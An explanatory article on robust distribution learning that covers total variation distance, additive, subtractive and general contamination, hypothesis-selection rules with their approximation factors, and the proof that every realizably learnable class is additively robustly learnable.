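# Additive, subtractive and known-level contamination in robust distribution learning

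## What is distribution learning, and how can its data be contaminated?

Distribution learning, which statisticians mostly call density estimation, is the task of estimating an unknown probability distribution from random samples. The learner is an algorithm that receives n independent draws from the unknown distribution and outputs a distribution that should be close to it. The learner is also given a set C of distributions, called the distribution class, that contains the unknown one. For example, C could be the set of all normal distributions on the real line.

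Real data seldom fit such an assumption exactly. Records go missing, records from other sources get mixed in, someone may plant false ones on purpose, and measurements modeled as normal are only approximately normal. Ideally, a class that is learnable from perfect data would also be learnable from slightly imperfect data, with a correspondingly small loss. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* that this always holds when data are added but can fail when data are missing. Stating either result requires a distance between distributions, a definition of learning and a definition of each kind of contamination.

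### Total variation distance

The distance is total variation, TV(p, q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions p and q give to the same event. Suppose one hospital classifies each case of a disease as mild, moderate or severe with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and at a second hospital the probabilities are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.45. The event "not severe" has probability 0.8 at the first hospital and 0.55 at the second. No event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.25.

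There are two other ways to get this number. One is to add up the absolute differences between the two probabilities at each outcome and halve the sum: (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. The other is to add up the smaller of the two probabilities at each outcome, which gives 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.75, and subtract the sum from 1. If we draw a pair of patients, one from each hospital's distribution, 0.75 is the highest probability with which their labels can be made to agree, so 0.25 is the lowest probability with which they differ. The University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) proves that the three methods always give the same distance. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common.

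Total variation does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. Moving a thousandth of the probability to the value one billion changes the distance by at most 0.001, but changes the mean by about a million. An estimate that is close in total variation therefore gives every event nearly the right probability, but its mean can still be far off.

### Learning from clean data

Suppose first that the samples really do come from some p in C. This is the realizable setting. Write A(S) for the distribution that a learner A outputs on the sample S. Ben-David and colleagues call C realizably learnable if there are a learner A and a function n(ε, δ) such that, for every p in C and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, a sample of n(ε, δ) or more draws from p gives

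TV(A(S), p) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The accuracy ε is the error we are willing to accept. The failure probability δ is needed because any sample can be unrepresentative by chance. The function n is the sample complexity of the class.

This definition is demanding mainly because n must be the same for every p in the class, though it may depend on the class itself. For example, the class of uniform distributions on finite sets of whole numbers is not learnable. Enough draws from any one of these distributions will eventually include every member of its set. But for any fixed n, the class contains uniform distributions on sets much larger than n, and n draws from such a set include at most n of its members and don't reveal what the others are.

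Normal distributions in d dimensions with unknown mean and identity covariance are much easier to learn. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the average of n draws misses the true mean by a distance on the order of √(d/n), and the total variation distance between two such distributions is of the same order as the distance between their means when the means are close. So on the order of d/ε² draws are enough for any fixed δ.

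Under this definition, the learner may output a distribution outside C and use unlimited computation time. The definition concerns whether the samples contain enough information, not whether an efficient algorithm exists.

### Adding foreign data

Now let p be the member of C that the learner was supposed to sample, and let o be the distribution it actually samples. In additive contamination at level η,

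o = (1 − η)p + ηq,

where q is any distribution at all. Each draw comes from p with probability 1 − η and from q otherwise, and nothing marks which is which. C is additively α-robustly learnable if a single learner guarantees, for every p in C, every q and every η between 0 and 1, that

TV(A(S), o) ≤ αη + ε with probability at least 1 − δ,

as soon as the sample has n(ε, δ) draws. If some finite α will do, C is additively robustly learnable. The constant α is the error factor. More data make ε as small as one likes, but they do not touch αη.

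The sample size n(ε, δ) does not depend on the contamination level η, and the learner is not given η. The same procedure must therefore handle every level and do well whenever the true level is low. In the known-level version of the model, the learner is given η in advance.

The model goes back to John Tukey, who in 1960 mixed a standard normal distribution with a small share of a normal distribution that had three times the standard deviation. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, recounts Tukey's finding that the sample standard deviation, the usual estimate of spread, stops outperforming the mean absolute deviation once about 2 observations in 1000 come from the wider distribution. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, traces mixtures of normals to Newcomb in 1886 but credits Tukey with seeing how sensitive standard procedures are to deviations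 nobody would notice. In 1964 Peter Huber let the contaminating distribution be arbitrary and unknown, and statisticians call the result Huber contamination.

### Removing data

In subtractive contamination the mixture runs the other way. The learner samples a distribution o for which there is some q with

p = (1 − η)o + ηq.

The clean distribution p consists of the part that stays, o, and the part that is removed, q. The guarantee has the same form as before, TV(A(S), o) ≤ αη + ε, and must hold for every o obtained this way from a member of C.

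Both definitions have an equivalent that does not mention q. For additive contamination it is

o(x) ≥ (1 − η)p(x) for every x,

and for subtractive contamination it is

o(x) ≤ p(x)/(1 − η) for every x,

where p(x) and o(x) are probabilities for discrete distributions and densities for continuous ones. To see the first equivalence, suppose the inequality holds. Then o − (1 − η)p is nowhere negative and has total mass η, so dividing it by η gives a genuine distribution, and that is the q of the definition. The second goes the same way with p and o exchanged. The inequalities also show that η works as an upper limit. Both become weaker as η grows, so data contaminated at level 0.05 also count as contaminated at level 0.1.

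*Introduction to Robust Statistics* gives a third, perhaps the most natural, description of removal, based on conditioning. The learner sees draws from p only when some event of probability 1 − η occurs. In the hospital, the event could be that a record survives. Suppose staff often transfer severe cases before anyone completes the file, so that each severe record survives with probability 0.5 and all others always survive. Severe cases make up a fifth of the total, so a tenth of all records is lost, and the remaining files follow the distribution of a patient given that their record survived.

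Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, call this selective censoring and prove that it covers every case of removal. Given any o that satisfies the upper bound, let a record with value x survive with probability

a(x) = (1 − η)o(x)/p(x).

The bound ensures that a(x) is at most 1. On average over p, a record survives with probability 1 − η, and the survivors follow o exactly. (They write the bound as (1 + ε)p(x), so ε = 0.1 in their notation corresponds to η = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091.) If every record survives with the same probability 0.9, then o equals p, and the only effect is the loss of a tenth of the sample. Removal distorts the distribution only when it is selective. The learner sees only the surviving records, so it has no direct sign that any were removed.

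### Doing both

General contamination permits addition and removal together. Here the sampled distribution o may be anything whatever, and the definition compares the learner's error with the distance from o to the nearest member of C:

TV(A(S), o) ≤ α · TV(o, C) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

This formula contains no reference to corruption. It can describe an adversary who shifts a member of C by some distance, or simply a requirement that the learner do nearly as well as the best approximation in C, wherever the data come from. Under the second reading, the property is called agnostic learnability. Some authors reserve "agnostic" for α = 1 and call the version with a larger constant semi-agnostic.

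The name "general" fits because every shift of total variation distance τ < 1 can be split into a removal and an addition, both at level τ. The overlap of p and o, the smaller of the two at each point, has mass 1 − τ. Removing the part of p above the overlap and rescaling is subtractive contamination at level τ. Mixing in the part of o above the overlap, with weight τ, then gives o.

In all three models the adversary is oblivious, meaning it alters the distribution before the sample is drawn. An adversary that sees the sample before making its changes is stronger.

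### The three models on one distribution

The first hospital's distribution, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, can illustrate all three models at η = 0.1. Under the additive model, a tenth of the files might come from a foreign ward with only severe cases. The hospital's own probabilities then shrink to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, and the foreign files raise the last to 0.28. Under the subtractive model, half the severe records might vanish, as above. This leaves masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which become about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11 after dividing by 0.9. Under the general model, a clerk might refile half the severe records as mild, which moves 0.1 of the probability from severe to mild.

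| Observed distribution | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Distance from the clean one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Additive: a tenth foreign, all severe | 0.450 | 0.270 | 0.280 | 0.080 |
| Subtractive: half the severe records missing | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.089 |
| General: half the severe records refiled as mild | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The density conditions imply that, at this level, addition cannot push the three probabilities below 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, and removal cannot push them above 0.556, 0.333 and 0.222. The refiled distribution violates both limits, since 0.1 is less than 0.18 and 0.6 is more than 0.556. Removal alone could produce it only at a level of at least 1/6. Addition alone would need a level of at least 1/2, which means at least half of all the files would have to be foreign to make the severe cases that rare.

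Added data can dilute an outcome, but at least a fraction 1 − η of its original probability always remains. Removal at level η, however, can completely erase any event of probability η or less. If two members of the class can be distinguished only by that event, the remaining data show no difference between them.

None of the distances in the table exceeds 0.1, and that is no accident of the example. Take any event B. Under additive contamination,

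o(B) − p(B) = η(q(B) − p(B)),

and since two probabilities never differ by more than 1, the left side never exceeds η in size. Under subtractive contamination the definition gives

p(B) − o(B) = η(q(B) − o(B)),

with the same conclusion. So each of them moves the distribution by at most η in total variation. The equations also explain why the table shows less than 0.1 in two rows. The shift is η times the distance between q and the distribution it joins, and in the additive row that distance is 0.8, because the hospital already had severe cases of its own. The full η is reached when the foreign files carry a label the hospital never uses, or when removal wipes out an outcome altogether.

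### Which distribution should the learner find?

The guarantees above measure the error against o, the observed target, but they could equally measure it against p, the clean target. A hospital that wants to know about its own patients wants p. A statistician who uses the normal distributions as a convenient approximation has no clean distribution to recover, so o is the only sensible target. Ben-David and colleagues define additive robustness with the observed target and call it Huber robustness when the target is clean.

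For most purposes the choice hardly matters. By the triangle inequality,

TV(A(S), p) ≤ TV(A(S), o) + TV(o, p) ≤ (αη + ε) + η = (α + 1)η + ε.

A learner with error factor α for the observed target therefore has a factor of at most α + 1 for the clean target, and vice versa. The argument uses only the fact that o and p are within η of each other, so it also applies to removal and general contamination. When two papers report factors that differ by 1, they may be using different targets.

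Both targets need the term αη, but for different reasons. Suppose C contains both the clean distribution of the table and the one in the additive row. If the files follow the additive row, either a foreign ward contributed a tenth of them or they are all clean, and even infinitely many files would not be enough to tell which. The two candidates for p lie 0.08 apart, so any output is wrong by at least 0.04 for one of them. This ambiguity does not matter when the target is the observed distribution o, which is the same in both cases. That target needs the term because q is arbitrary and may be as unlearnable as the uniform distributions on large unknown sets. The learner cannot approximate that part of o, so it must be allowed an error proportional to the part's weight.

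A guarantee of this form is nontrivial only when αη is below 1. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so once η reaches 1/α, the bound αη + ε holds for every output, including one that ignores the data. With α = 3 this happens when a third of the data is foreign, and with α = 10 when a tenth is. The definitions cover all η between 0 and 1, but a larger α narrows the range in which the guarantee is nontrivial. A proof that a class is not robustly learnable for any α must therefore show that learning fails at arbitrarily small levels of contamination.

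### What follows from the definitions alone

A few relations between the notions need no further proof. For every α:

- If C is α-robustly learnable under general contamination, it is also additively α-robustly learnable and subtractively α-robustly learnable.
- If C is additively α-robustly learnable, it is realizably learnable.
- If C is subtractively α-robustly learnable, it is realizably learnable.

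The first holds because addition and removal at level η both give TV(o, C) ≤ η, so a bound of α · TV(o, C) + ε is at least as good as αη + ε. The other two follow from setting q = p in either definition. Then o = p for every η, so the guarantee holds for all η at once, and applying it with η = ε/α gives error at most 2ε.

The reverse directions, whether realizable learnability implies learnability under additive contamination or under subtractive contamination, are harder to settle. The corresponding question has been answered for binary classification, where the task is to learn a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples. A class of rules is learnable from perfect labels exactly when it is learnable agnostically, and both are equivalent to the class having a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. One might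 expect the same equivalence between realizable and robust learnability for distributions.

Mean estimation also suggests that removing data does less harm than adding it, but this does not settle what happens to a whole class of distributions in total variation. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* points out that a single added point can shift a sample's average by any amount, while a removed point can do much damage only if the sample already contained an extreme value. For this reason, most of the book deals with additive and general contamination.

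A learner that withstands removal and another that withstands addition do not obviously combine into one that withstands both. Ben-David and colleagues find it intuitive that a class with both properties is robustly learnable in general, but know of no immediate proof. Their argument for general robustness needs only the learner that withstands removal, and uses a technique for choosing among candidate distributions when none is exactly right. The definitions also don't determine the size of α in each case, or what a learner loses by not knowing η.

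## How does a learner choose between candidates when none is exactly right?

Hypothesis selection starts from a finite list of candidate distributions h₁, ..., h_N and a sample from o, which need not be on the list. The learner should output a distribution nearly as close to o as the best candidate is. Write

opt = the smallest of the distances TV(o, h₁), ..., TV(o, h_N).

If we treat the list as a distribution class C, then opt is TV(o, C), the distance used in the definition of general contamination. A guarantee of α · opt + ε therefore makes every finite class α-robustly learnable. Selection also helps with infinite classes if the learner can first build a suitable list. For example, the learner for additive contamination builds its list by running a clean-data learner on many subsets of its sample.

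Estimating all N distances from the sample and taking the smallest fails on large domains. Let h be the uniform distribution on the numbers from 1 to a million, and let o be either h itself or the uniform distribution on a randomly chosen half of those numbers. The distance between o and h is 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. But a hundred draws from o will contain no repeated number about 99 times in 100, and without a repeat the two cases look the same. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, point out that the number of draws needed to estimate such a distance grows with the size of the domain, so on the real line no finite number is enough. A learner can still find a nearly closest candidate without knowing how close it is.

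### Two candidates

The Scheffé set of two candidates is the event on which the first gives the higher probability (or density),

A = {x : h₁(x) > h₂(x)}.

To choose between candidates h₁ and h₂, the learner uses an event A that maximizes h₁(A) − h₂(A). This maximum equals TV(h₁, h₂). The probability of a single event is easy to estimate, however large the domain, so the learner computes F(A), the fraction of the sample that falls in A, and picks the candidate whose probability for A is closer to F(A).

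Suppose h₁(A) = 0.7 and h₂(A) = 0.3, and ignore sampling error for the moment. The learner picks h₂ only if o(A) is 0.5 or less. In that case h₁ is off by at least 0.2 on the event A, so TV(o, h₁) is at least 0.2, half the distance between the candidates. The learner can thus pick the worse candidate only when the better one is itself a poor fit. By the triangle inequality,

TV(o, h₂) ≤ TV(o, h₁) + TV(h₁, h₂) ≤ TV(o, h₁) + 2 TV(o, h₁),

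which is three times the best distance.

### A longer list

Yatracos introduced the corresponding rule for longer lists, the minimum-distance rule, in *Rates of Convergence of Minimum Distance Estimators and Kolmogorov's Entropy* (1985). Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi developed it in their 2001 book *Combinatorial Methods in Density Estimation*. The rule has four steps.

1. For every pair i < j, form the Scheffé set of hᵢ and hⱼ. Together these are the Yatracos sets of the list.
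2. For each set A, compute the fraction F(A) of the sample that lies in it.
3. Give each candidate h a score, the largest value of |h(A) − F(A)| over all the sets.
4. Output the candidate with the lowest score.

To prove the guarantee, let h* be the best candidate, ĥ the output, and γ the largest sampling error |F(A) − o(A)| over all the sets. No event separates h* from o by more than opt, so the score of h* is at most opt + γ. The output has the lowest score, so its score is at most opt + γ as well. Now take A to be the Scheffé set of ĥ and h*. Then

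TV(ĥ, h*) = |ĥ(A) − h*(A)| ≤ |ĥ(A) − F(A)| + |F(A) − h*(A)| ≤ 2(opt + γ),

and therefore

TV(ĥ, o) ≤ TV(ĥ, h*) + TV(h*, o) ≤ 3 opt + 2γ.

If the sample is large enough to make γ at most ε/2, the error is at most 3 opt + ε. The learner does not need to know opt.

Suppose a hospital has a thousand patient files and three candidate models for the season in which its patients fall ill. To exclude sampling error, assume that the frequencies in the files equal the true probabilities.

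| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter or spring | Winter or autumn | Score | Distance from files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| h₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| h₃ | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Files | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.50 | | |

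The Scheffé set of h₁ and h₂ is "winter or spring". The other two pairs share the set "winter or autumn". The rule picks h₂, although h₁ is closer. Compared with h₂, the files contain 0.15 more winter cases and 0.07 fewer spring cases, and on the event "winter or spring" these errors largely cancel. On "winter or autumn" they cancel completely. A score can never exceed the true distance by more than the sampling error, but it can be well below it. The output's distance of 0.22 is still within the guarantee, which is 3 × 0.12 = 0.36. (With four outcomes and a thousand files, one would of course compute the distances directly. The rule is for domains where that is impossible.)

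The Scheffé tournament is a simpler alternative. It runs the two-candidate test on every pair and outputs the candidate with the most wins. *Nearly-Linear Time Private Hypothesis Selection with the Optimal Approximation Factor* (2025) gives its factor as 9, which comes from applying the factor 3 twice. If the winner lost to h*, it must have beaten some candidate that beat h*, since otherwise h* would have more wins. Up to sampling error, that candidate is within 3 opt of o, and the winner is within 9 opt.

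### Why long lists cost so little

By Hoeffding's inequality, the frequency of one fixed event in n draws misses its probability by more than γ with probability at most 2e^(−2nγ²). A list of N candidates has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any of the frequencies is off by more than γ is below N²e^(−2nγ²). Setting γ = ε/2 and requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ (4 ln N + 2 ln(1/δ)) / ε².

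For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a thousand candidates require about 14,700 draws and a million candidates about 25,800. These numbers do not depend on the size of the domain. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to events chosen without looking at the sample, so a learner that builds its list of candidates from data needs fresh data to choose from it.

Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar (2026), in *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection*, show that no method can improve on this sample size by more than a constant factor, even when o is on the list. Their domain consists of k pairs of outcomes, and each candidate favours one side of every pair by a margin proportional to ε. With k on the order of log N, they can choose N candidates so that any two favour different sides on at least a quarter of the pairs. The candidates are then at least 3ε apart, so an estimate accurate to ε would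 identify the right one. Identifying one of N candidates takes on the order of log N of information, and each draw provides only on the order of ε², so the learner needs on the order of (log N)/ε² draws.

### Why 3 is the best factor on the list

Bousquet and colleagues claimed in 2019 that no rule that must choose from the list can guarantee a factor below 3, even with two candidates, unless its sample size grows with the size of the domain. In *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* (2025), Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues found a gap in the proof and gave a corrected version.

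We divide a very large domain of M values into four quarters, and each quarter into blocks of ℓ values. We measure probabilities in units of 1/M, so the uniform distribution gives every value 1, and let β = 1/(ℓ − 1). Candidate h₁ gives 1 + β to each value in the first quarter, 1 − β to each in the second, and 1 to the rest. Candidate h₂ does the same with the third and fourth quarters.

The sampled distribution o is a disguised version of one of the candidates. The disguise for h₁ lowers the probability of one random value in each block of the first quarter to 0, and raises the probability of one value in each block of the second quarter to 2. Every block then has total probability ℓ, as it would under the uniform distribution.

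The absolute difference between o and h₁ is 1 + β at the picked value in each block of the first two quarters, and zero elsewhere. In those same blocks, o differs from h₂ by 1 at the picked value and by β at each of the other ℓ − 1 values, for a total of 2 per block. The tilt of h₂ adds ℓβ = 1 + β for each block of the last two quarters. The distances from o to h₂ and h₁ are therefore in the ratio (3 + β) to (1 + β). With blocks of 101 values, h₂ is about 2.98 times as far from o as h₁.

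But the learner cannot tell which candidate o came from. As long as no two draws land in the same block, the sample is distributed exactly like draws from the uniform distribution, whichever candidate was used. For any fixed sample size, a large enough M makes a shared block as unlikely as we like. The learner's choice is then no better than a coin toss, and half the time its output is almost three times as far from o as the best candidate is. The 2019 proof scattered the altered values over a whole half of the domain without assigning one to each block. Aamand and colleagues noticed that the sample then differs slightly from a uniform one even when no value repeats. Bousquet and his co-authors have since corrected their manuscript.

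### Answers from off the list

The uniform distribution is a much safer answer than either candidate. If h₁ is in disguise, it differs from o by 2 in each block of the first two quarters, and if h₂ is in disguise, it differs by 2 in each block of the last two. Its distance is therefore always about twice the best. No other output does better on average. At a typical value in the first quarter, o has probability 1 if h₂ is in disguise. If h₁ is, the probability is nearly always 1 + β and occasionally 0. The median is 1, and guessing the median gives the smallest expected absolute error. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2014) had already proved in *Near-Optimal Density Estimation in Near-Linear Time Using Variable-Width Histograms* that no algorithm with a bounded sample size can guarantee a factor below 2, whatever kind of distribution it outputs.

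Bousquet and colleagues showed that the factor 2 is achievable for every finite list. The idea is to look for a distribution u that is at least as close to every candidate as o is, up to ε:

TV(u, hᵢ) ≤ TV(o, hᵢ) + ε for every i.

Any such u will do, because

TV(o, u) ≤ TV(o, h*) + TV(h*, u) ≤ 2 opt + ε.

At least one exists, since o itself meets the conditions. But the learner doesn't know the distances on the right and cannot estimate them. One of the paper's two methods replaces them with lower bounds, which all start at 0. If some u is within ε of meeting all the current bounds, the learner outputs it. Otherwise, the minimax theorem for zero-sum games gives a set of test functions. Their averages under o, which are easy to estimate, prove that the learner can raise at least one bound by ε. No distance exceeds 1, so the procedure ends after at most about N/ε rounds.

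This method requires many more samples than the minimum-distance rule. The 2019 bounds grow either roughly with √N or with the logarithm of the domain size. *Statistically Near-Optimal Hypothesis Selection* (Bousquet, Braverman and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number to about log N/ε² for a fixed failure probability, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. In November 2026 Kale and colleagues removed those factors, so achieving the factor 2 now takes the same number of samples, up to a constant, as achieving the factor 3. A concurrent preprint by Aamand and five co-authors, *A good way to find good hypotheses*, reaches the same bound.

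Among distributions not on the list, mixtures of the candidates would be the most convenient outputs, because N weights describe them completely. With two candidates, a mixture can achieve the factor 2. For N candidates, Aamand and colleagues proved that the best factor for mixtures is 3 − 2/N, so the advantage over a single candidate vanishes as the list grows.

### Running time

The definitions of learnability put no limit on computation, but the selection step has become much faster. The original minimum-distance rule compares N candidates on about N² sets. Mahalanabis and Štefankovič (2007), in *Density estimation in linear time*, modified it to need only quadratically many computations. Aliakbarpour, Bun and Smith (2024), in *Optimal Hypothesis Selection in (Almost) Linear Time*, gave the first algorithm with factor 3 that runs in time almost linear in N, but the time also grows as 1/δ³.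 The usual remedy, running an algorithm several times with a moderate δ and keeping the best output, doesn't work here because finding the best output is another selection problem, and the combined factor would be 9.

*Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians* (Zou, October 2026) solved this. The algorithm compares the candidates with a common reference, the weighted median of their densities at each point, and adjusts the weights each round to move the reference closer to o. Averaged over the rounds, the reference is within about 2 opt of o. The algorithm then outputs the candidate closest to the reference, which adds about opt to the error and gives the factor 3.

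| Algorithm | Factor | Running time, up to constants and logarithmic factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum distance, Yatracos | 3 | N³/ε² |
| Mahalanabis and Štefankovič | 3 | N²/ε² |
| Aliakbarpour and colleagues | 3 | N/(δ³ε³) |
| Aamand and colleagues | 3 | N/(δε²) |
| Zou | 3 | N/ε² |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2021 | 2 | polynomial in N and the domain size |
| Kale and colleagues | 2 | N/ε² + 1/ε⁴ |

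The 2021 algorithm with factor 2 would never finish on the real line, since its running time grows with the size of the domain. Kale and colleagues avoid this by also working with weighted quantiles of the candidates' values, which they compute only at sampled points. They average these quantiles and rescale the result to total probability 1. The output need not be a mixture of the candidates, so the limit of 3 − 2/N does not apply.

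## Why can every learnable class still be learned when foreign data are added?

Ben-David and colleagues proved that every realizably learnable class is also additively robustly learnable. From enough draws of o = (1 − η)p + ηq, a single learner that does not know η achieves, with probability at least 1 − δ,

TV(A(S), p) ≤ 2η + ε and TV(A(S), o) ≤ 3η + ε.

The second bound follows from the first, since o and p are at most η apart. Additive robustness implies realizable learnability by definition, so the two properties are equivalent.

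Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, had already given a guarantee of this kind for totally bounded classes. A class is totally bounded if, for any accuracy, there is a finite list of candidates such that every member of the class is within that accuracy of one of them. Their learner runs a Scheffé tournament on this list. It doesn't use η, and its error is a little over 8η once the sample is large.

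Many learnable classes have no such list. For example, the normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0, 100, 200 and so on barely overlap, so no finite list contains a good approximation to every one of them. Ben-David and colleagues build the list from the data, so it only has to contain a good approximation to p, the member of the class behind this sample.

### The algorithm

Let L be a learner that works on clean data. The robust learner has three steps.

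1. Split the sample at random into a first part of n₁ draws and a second part of n₂ draws.
2. Run L on every subset of the first part. This gives a list of up to 2^n₁ candidates.
3. Choose from the list with the minimum-distance rule, using the second part to compute the frequencies F(A).

Suppose C consists of the normal distributions with variance 1, and L outputs the one whose mean is the average of its sample. Let p have mean 0, and let a fifth of all draws be foreign values near 8. If the first part is 0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 8.0, the learner runs L on each of its 31 nonempty subsets. All five values give a candidate with mean 1.74, and the four without 8.0 give one with mean 0.175.

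To compare these two, the rule uses the event that a value lies below their midpoint, 0.96. This event has probability 0.22 under the first candidate and 0.78 under the second. In a large second part, about 0.66 of the values lie below the midpoint, because 0.83 of the clean ones do and none of the foreign ones. Since 0.66 is closer to 0.78 than to 0.22, the rule selects the second candidate, which is at distance 0.07 from p, while the first is at distance 0.62.

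The value 8.0 is an obvious outlier here, but the algorithm never tests whether individual values are foreign, so it also works for classes in which no value looks out of place.

### Why one candidate is good

We can think of each record as generated by drawing one value from p and another from q, then tossing a coin that picks the value from p with probability 1 − η. The learner sees only the value picked, which is a draw from o. Because the coin does not depend on either value, if we fix the results of all the coin tosses, the values picked from p are independent draws from p, just as they would be without contamination.

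The clean records in the first part are one of the subsets the learner tries, so it runs L at least once on a genuine sample from p, even though it never sees the coins.

Most of the other subsets are useless. For example, the smaller half of the clean values contains no foreign record, but it isn't an independent sample from p, so L may output anything. The proof needs only one good candidate, and the selection step rejects the rest.

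The clean subset must also be large enough for L. With high probability, at least a fraction 1 − η − 2ε/9 of the first part is clean. This fraction is at least one half as long as η is at most 1/2 − 2ε/9. For any larger η, the bound 2η + ε exceeds 1 and holds for every output. It is therefore enough to make the first part twice as large as the sample L needs, whatever η is. Ben-David and colleagues require L to have accuracy ε/9 and failure probability δ/5, so the list contains, with high probability, a candidate h* with

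TV(h*, p) ≤ ε/9.

### From one good candidate to 2η + ε

The second part of the sample is contaminated too, so its frequencies are slightly wrong. Take any of the Yatracos sets A. Among the clean records of the second part, the frequency of A is within ε/9 of p(A). The foreign records make up at most a fraction η + 2ε/9 of the second part, and they can shift the overall frequency by at most that much. Together this gives

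|F(A) − p(A)| ≤ η + ε/3 for every Yatracos set A.

The rest is the proof of the minimum-distance rule with p as the target. The score of h* is at most ε/9 + η + ε/3 = η + 4ε/9, and the output ĥ has a score no higher than that. On the Scheffé set of ĥ and h*, the two therefore differ by at most twice this amount, and so

TV(ĥ, p) ≤ TV(ĥ, h*) + TV(h*, p) ≤ (2η + 8ε/9) + ε/9 = 2η + ε.

The argument can fail at five points, each with probability at most δ/5: the share of clean records in the whole sample, the share in each of its two parts, the run of L on the clean subset, and the frequencies in the second part.

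Applying the selection rule's factor of 3 directly to o would have given 3η for the observed target and 4η for the clean one. One of the three terms in that factor is the distance between the best candidate and the target. When the target is p, this term is negligible because the best candidate is almost exact.

Selection also requires the second part to be independent of the list. An adversary that sees the sample before adding to it can break this independence by choosing the foreign records in the first part based on the clean ones in the second. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) proved in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* that the theorem is false for such adversaries.

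### How much data and computation it takes

Write n(ε, δ) for the sample size that L needs on clean data. The proof uses

n₁ ≥ the larger of 2n(ε/9, δ/5) and 162(1 + ln(5/δ))/ε²,

n₂ ≥ 162(2n₁ + ln(5/δ))/ε².

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term in the first line is about 90,800 for every class. If L needs no more than that, n₂ is about 2.9 billion. The list then has up to 2^90,800 candidates, a number with more than 27,000 digits.

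For normal distributions on the line with known variance, L is the sample average, and n(ε/9, δ/5) is only about 8,600, so the general term determines n₁. Without that term, n₁ would be about 17,100, and the number of subsets would still have more than 5,000 digits.

The second part can be much smaller than the list because selection needs a sample proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates. The logarithm of 2^n₁ is about 0.69n₁, so selecting from a list that long takes only on the order of n₁/ε² draws. For normal distributions in d dimensions, the total is on the order of d/ε⁴ draws, compared with d/ε² for clean data.

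The constants are larger than necessary. If we instead treat the second part as n₂ draws from o, which differs from p by at most η on every event, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same error bound with about 57 million draws rather than 2.9 billion. Reducing the number of draws this way doesn't help with the running time, since the learner still has to try every subset.

The theorem therefore shows that the contaminated sample contains enough information to determine p up to 2η + ε, but this algorithm could not extract it in practice. Ben-David and colleagues point this out and think that an efficient method for every learnable class may be too much to hope for. Researchers have found efficient algorithms for particular classes, such as the normal distributions, but these work quite differently.

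A similar construction in classification is also inefficient. In *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021) turn a learner for perfect labels into an agnostic one. They run the learner on every labelling of a set of unlabelled examples that some rule in the class could produce, and keep the output with the fewest errors on fresh labelled data. Unless P = NP, no general construction that outputs rules from the class can be efficient. Halfspaces, the rules that put a flat boundary between yes and no, can be learned efficiently from perfect labels, but finding the best halfspace for arbitrary labels is NP-hard.

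### Is 2 the best factor?

Ben-David and colleagues knew of no lower bound on the factor for additive contamination. They considered a small constant such as 2 consistent with the known limits for hypothesis selection, which are 3 when the answer must come from the list and 2 when it can be any distribution.

The proofs of those limits are for general contamination and do not apply to additive contamination. The hard examples of Bousquet and colleagues lower the probability of some hidden values to zero, which adding data cannot do.

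Some lower bounds for the additive model are older than the theorem. Chen, Gao and Ren proved a general one in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), and Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues gave another in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017). Both use the fact that contamination at level η can make two distributions indistinguishable if they are at most η/(1 − η) apart. Any output is then at least half the distance between them away from one of the two. For small η, this rules out factors below about 1/2 for the clean target.

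A class with more than two members gives a stronger bound. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and C contains the ten distributions that are uniform on nine of them. Suppose also that a tenth of the data is foreign and always equals the one outcome that the clean distribution p never produces. Each of the other nine outcomes then has probability 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, and so does the foreign one. The learner therefore sees the uniform distribution on all ten outcomes, whichever member of C is p.

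If the learner's output puts all its probability on the ten outcomes, at least one of them gets 0.1 or more. If that outcome is the one missing from p, the error is at least 0.1, which is η. Putting some probability outside the ten outcomes only increases the error. The same construction with k outcomes forces an error of η when η = 1/k, so no factor below 1 can work for every learnable class, even when the contamination is slight.

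A different selection step achieves this factor. Bousquet and colleagues' method finds a distribution u that is at least as close to every candidate as o is, up to a small error γ. Applied to the list of Ben-David and colleagues, it gives

TV(u, p) ≤ TV(u, h*) + TV(h*, p) ≤ TV(o, h*) + γ + TV(h*, p) ≤ η + γ + 2 TV(h*, p).

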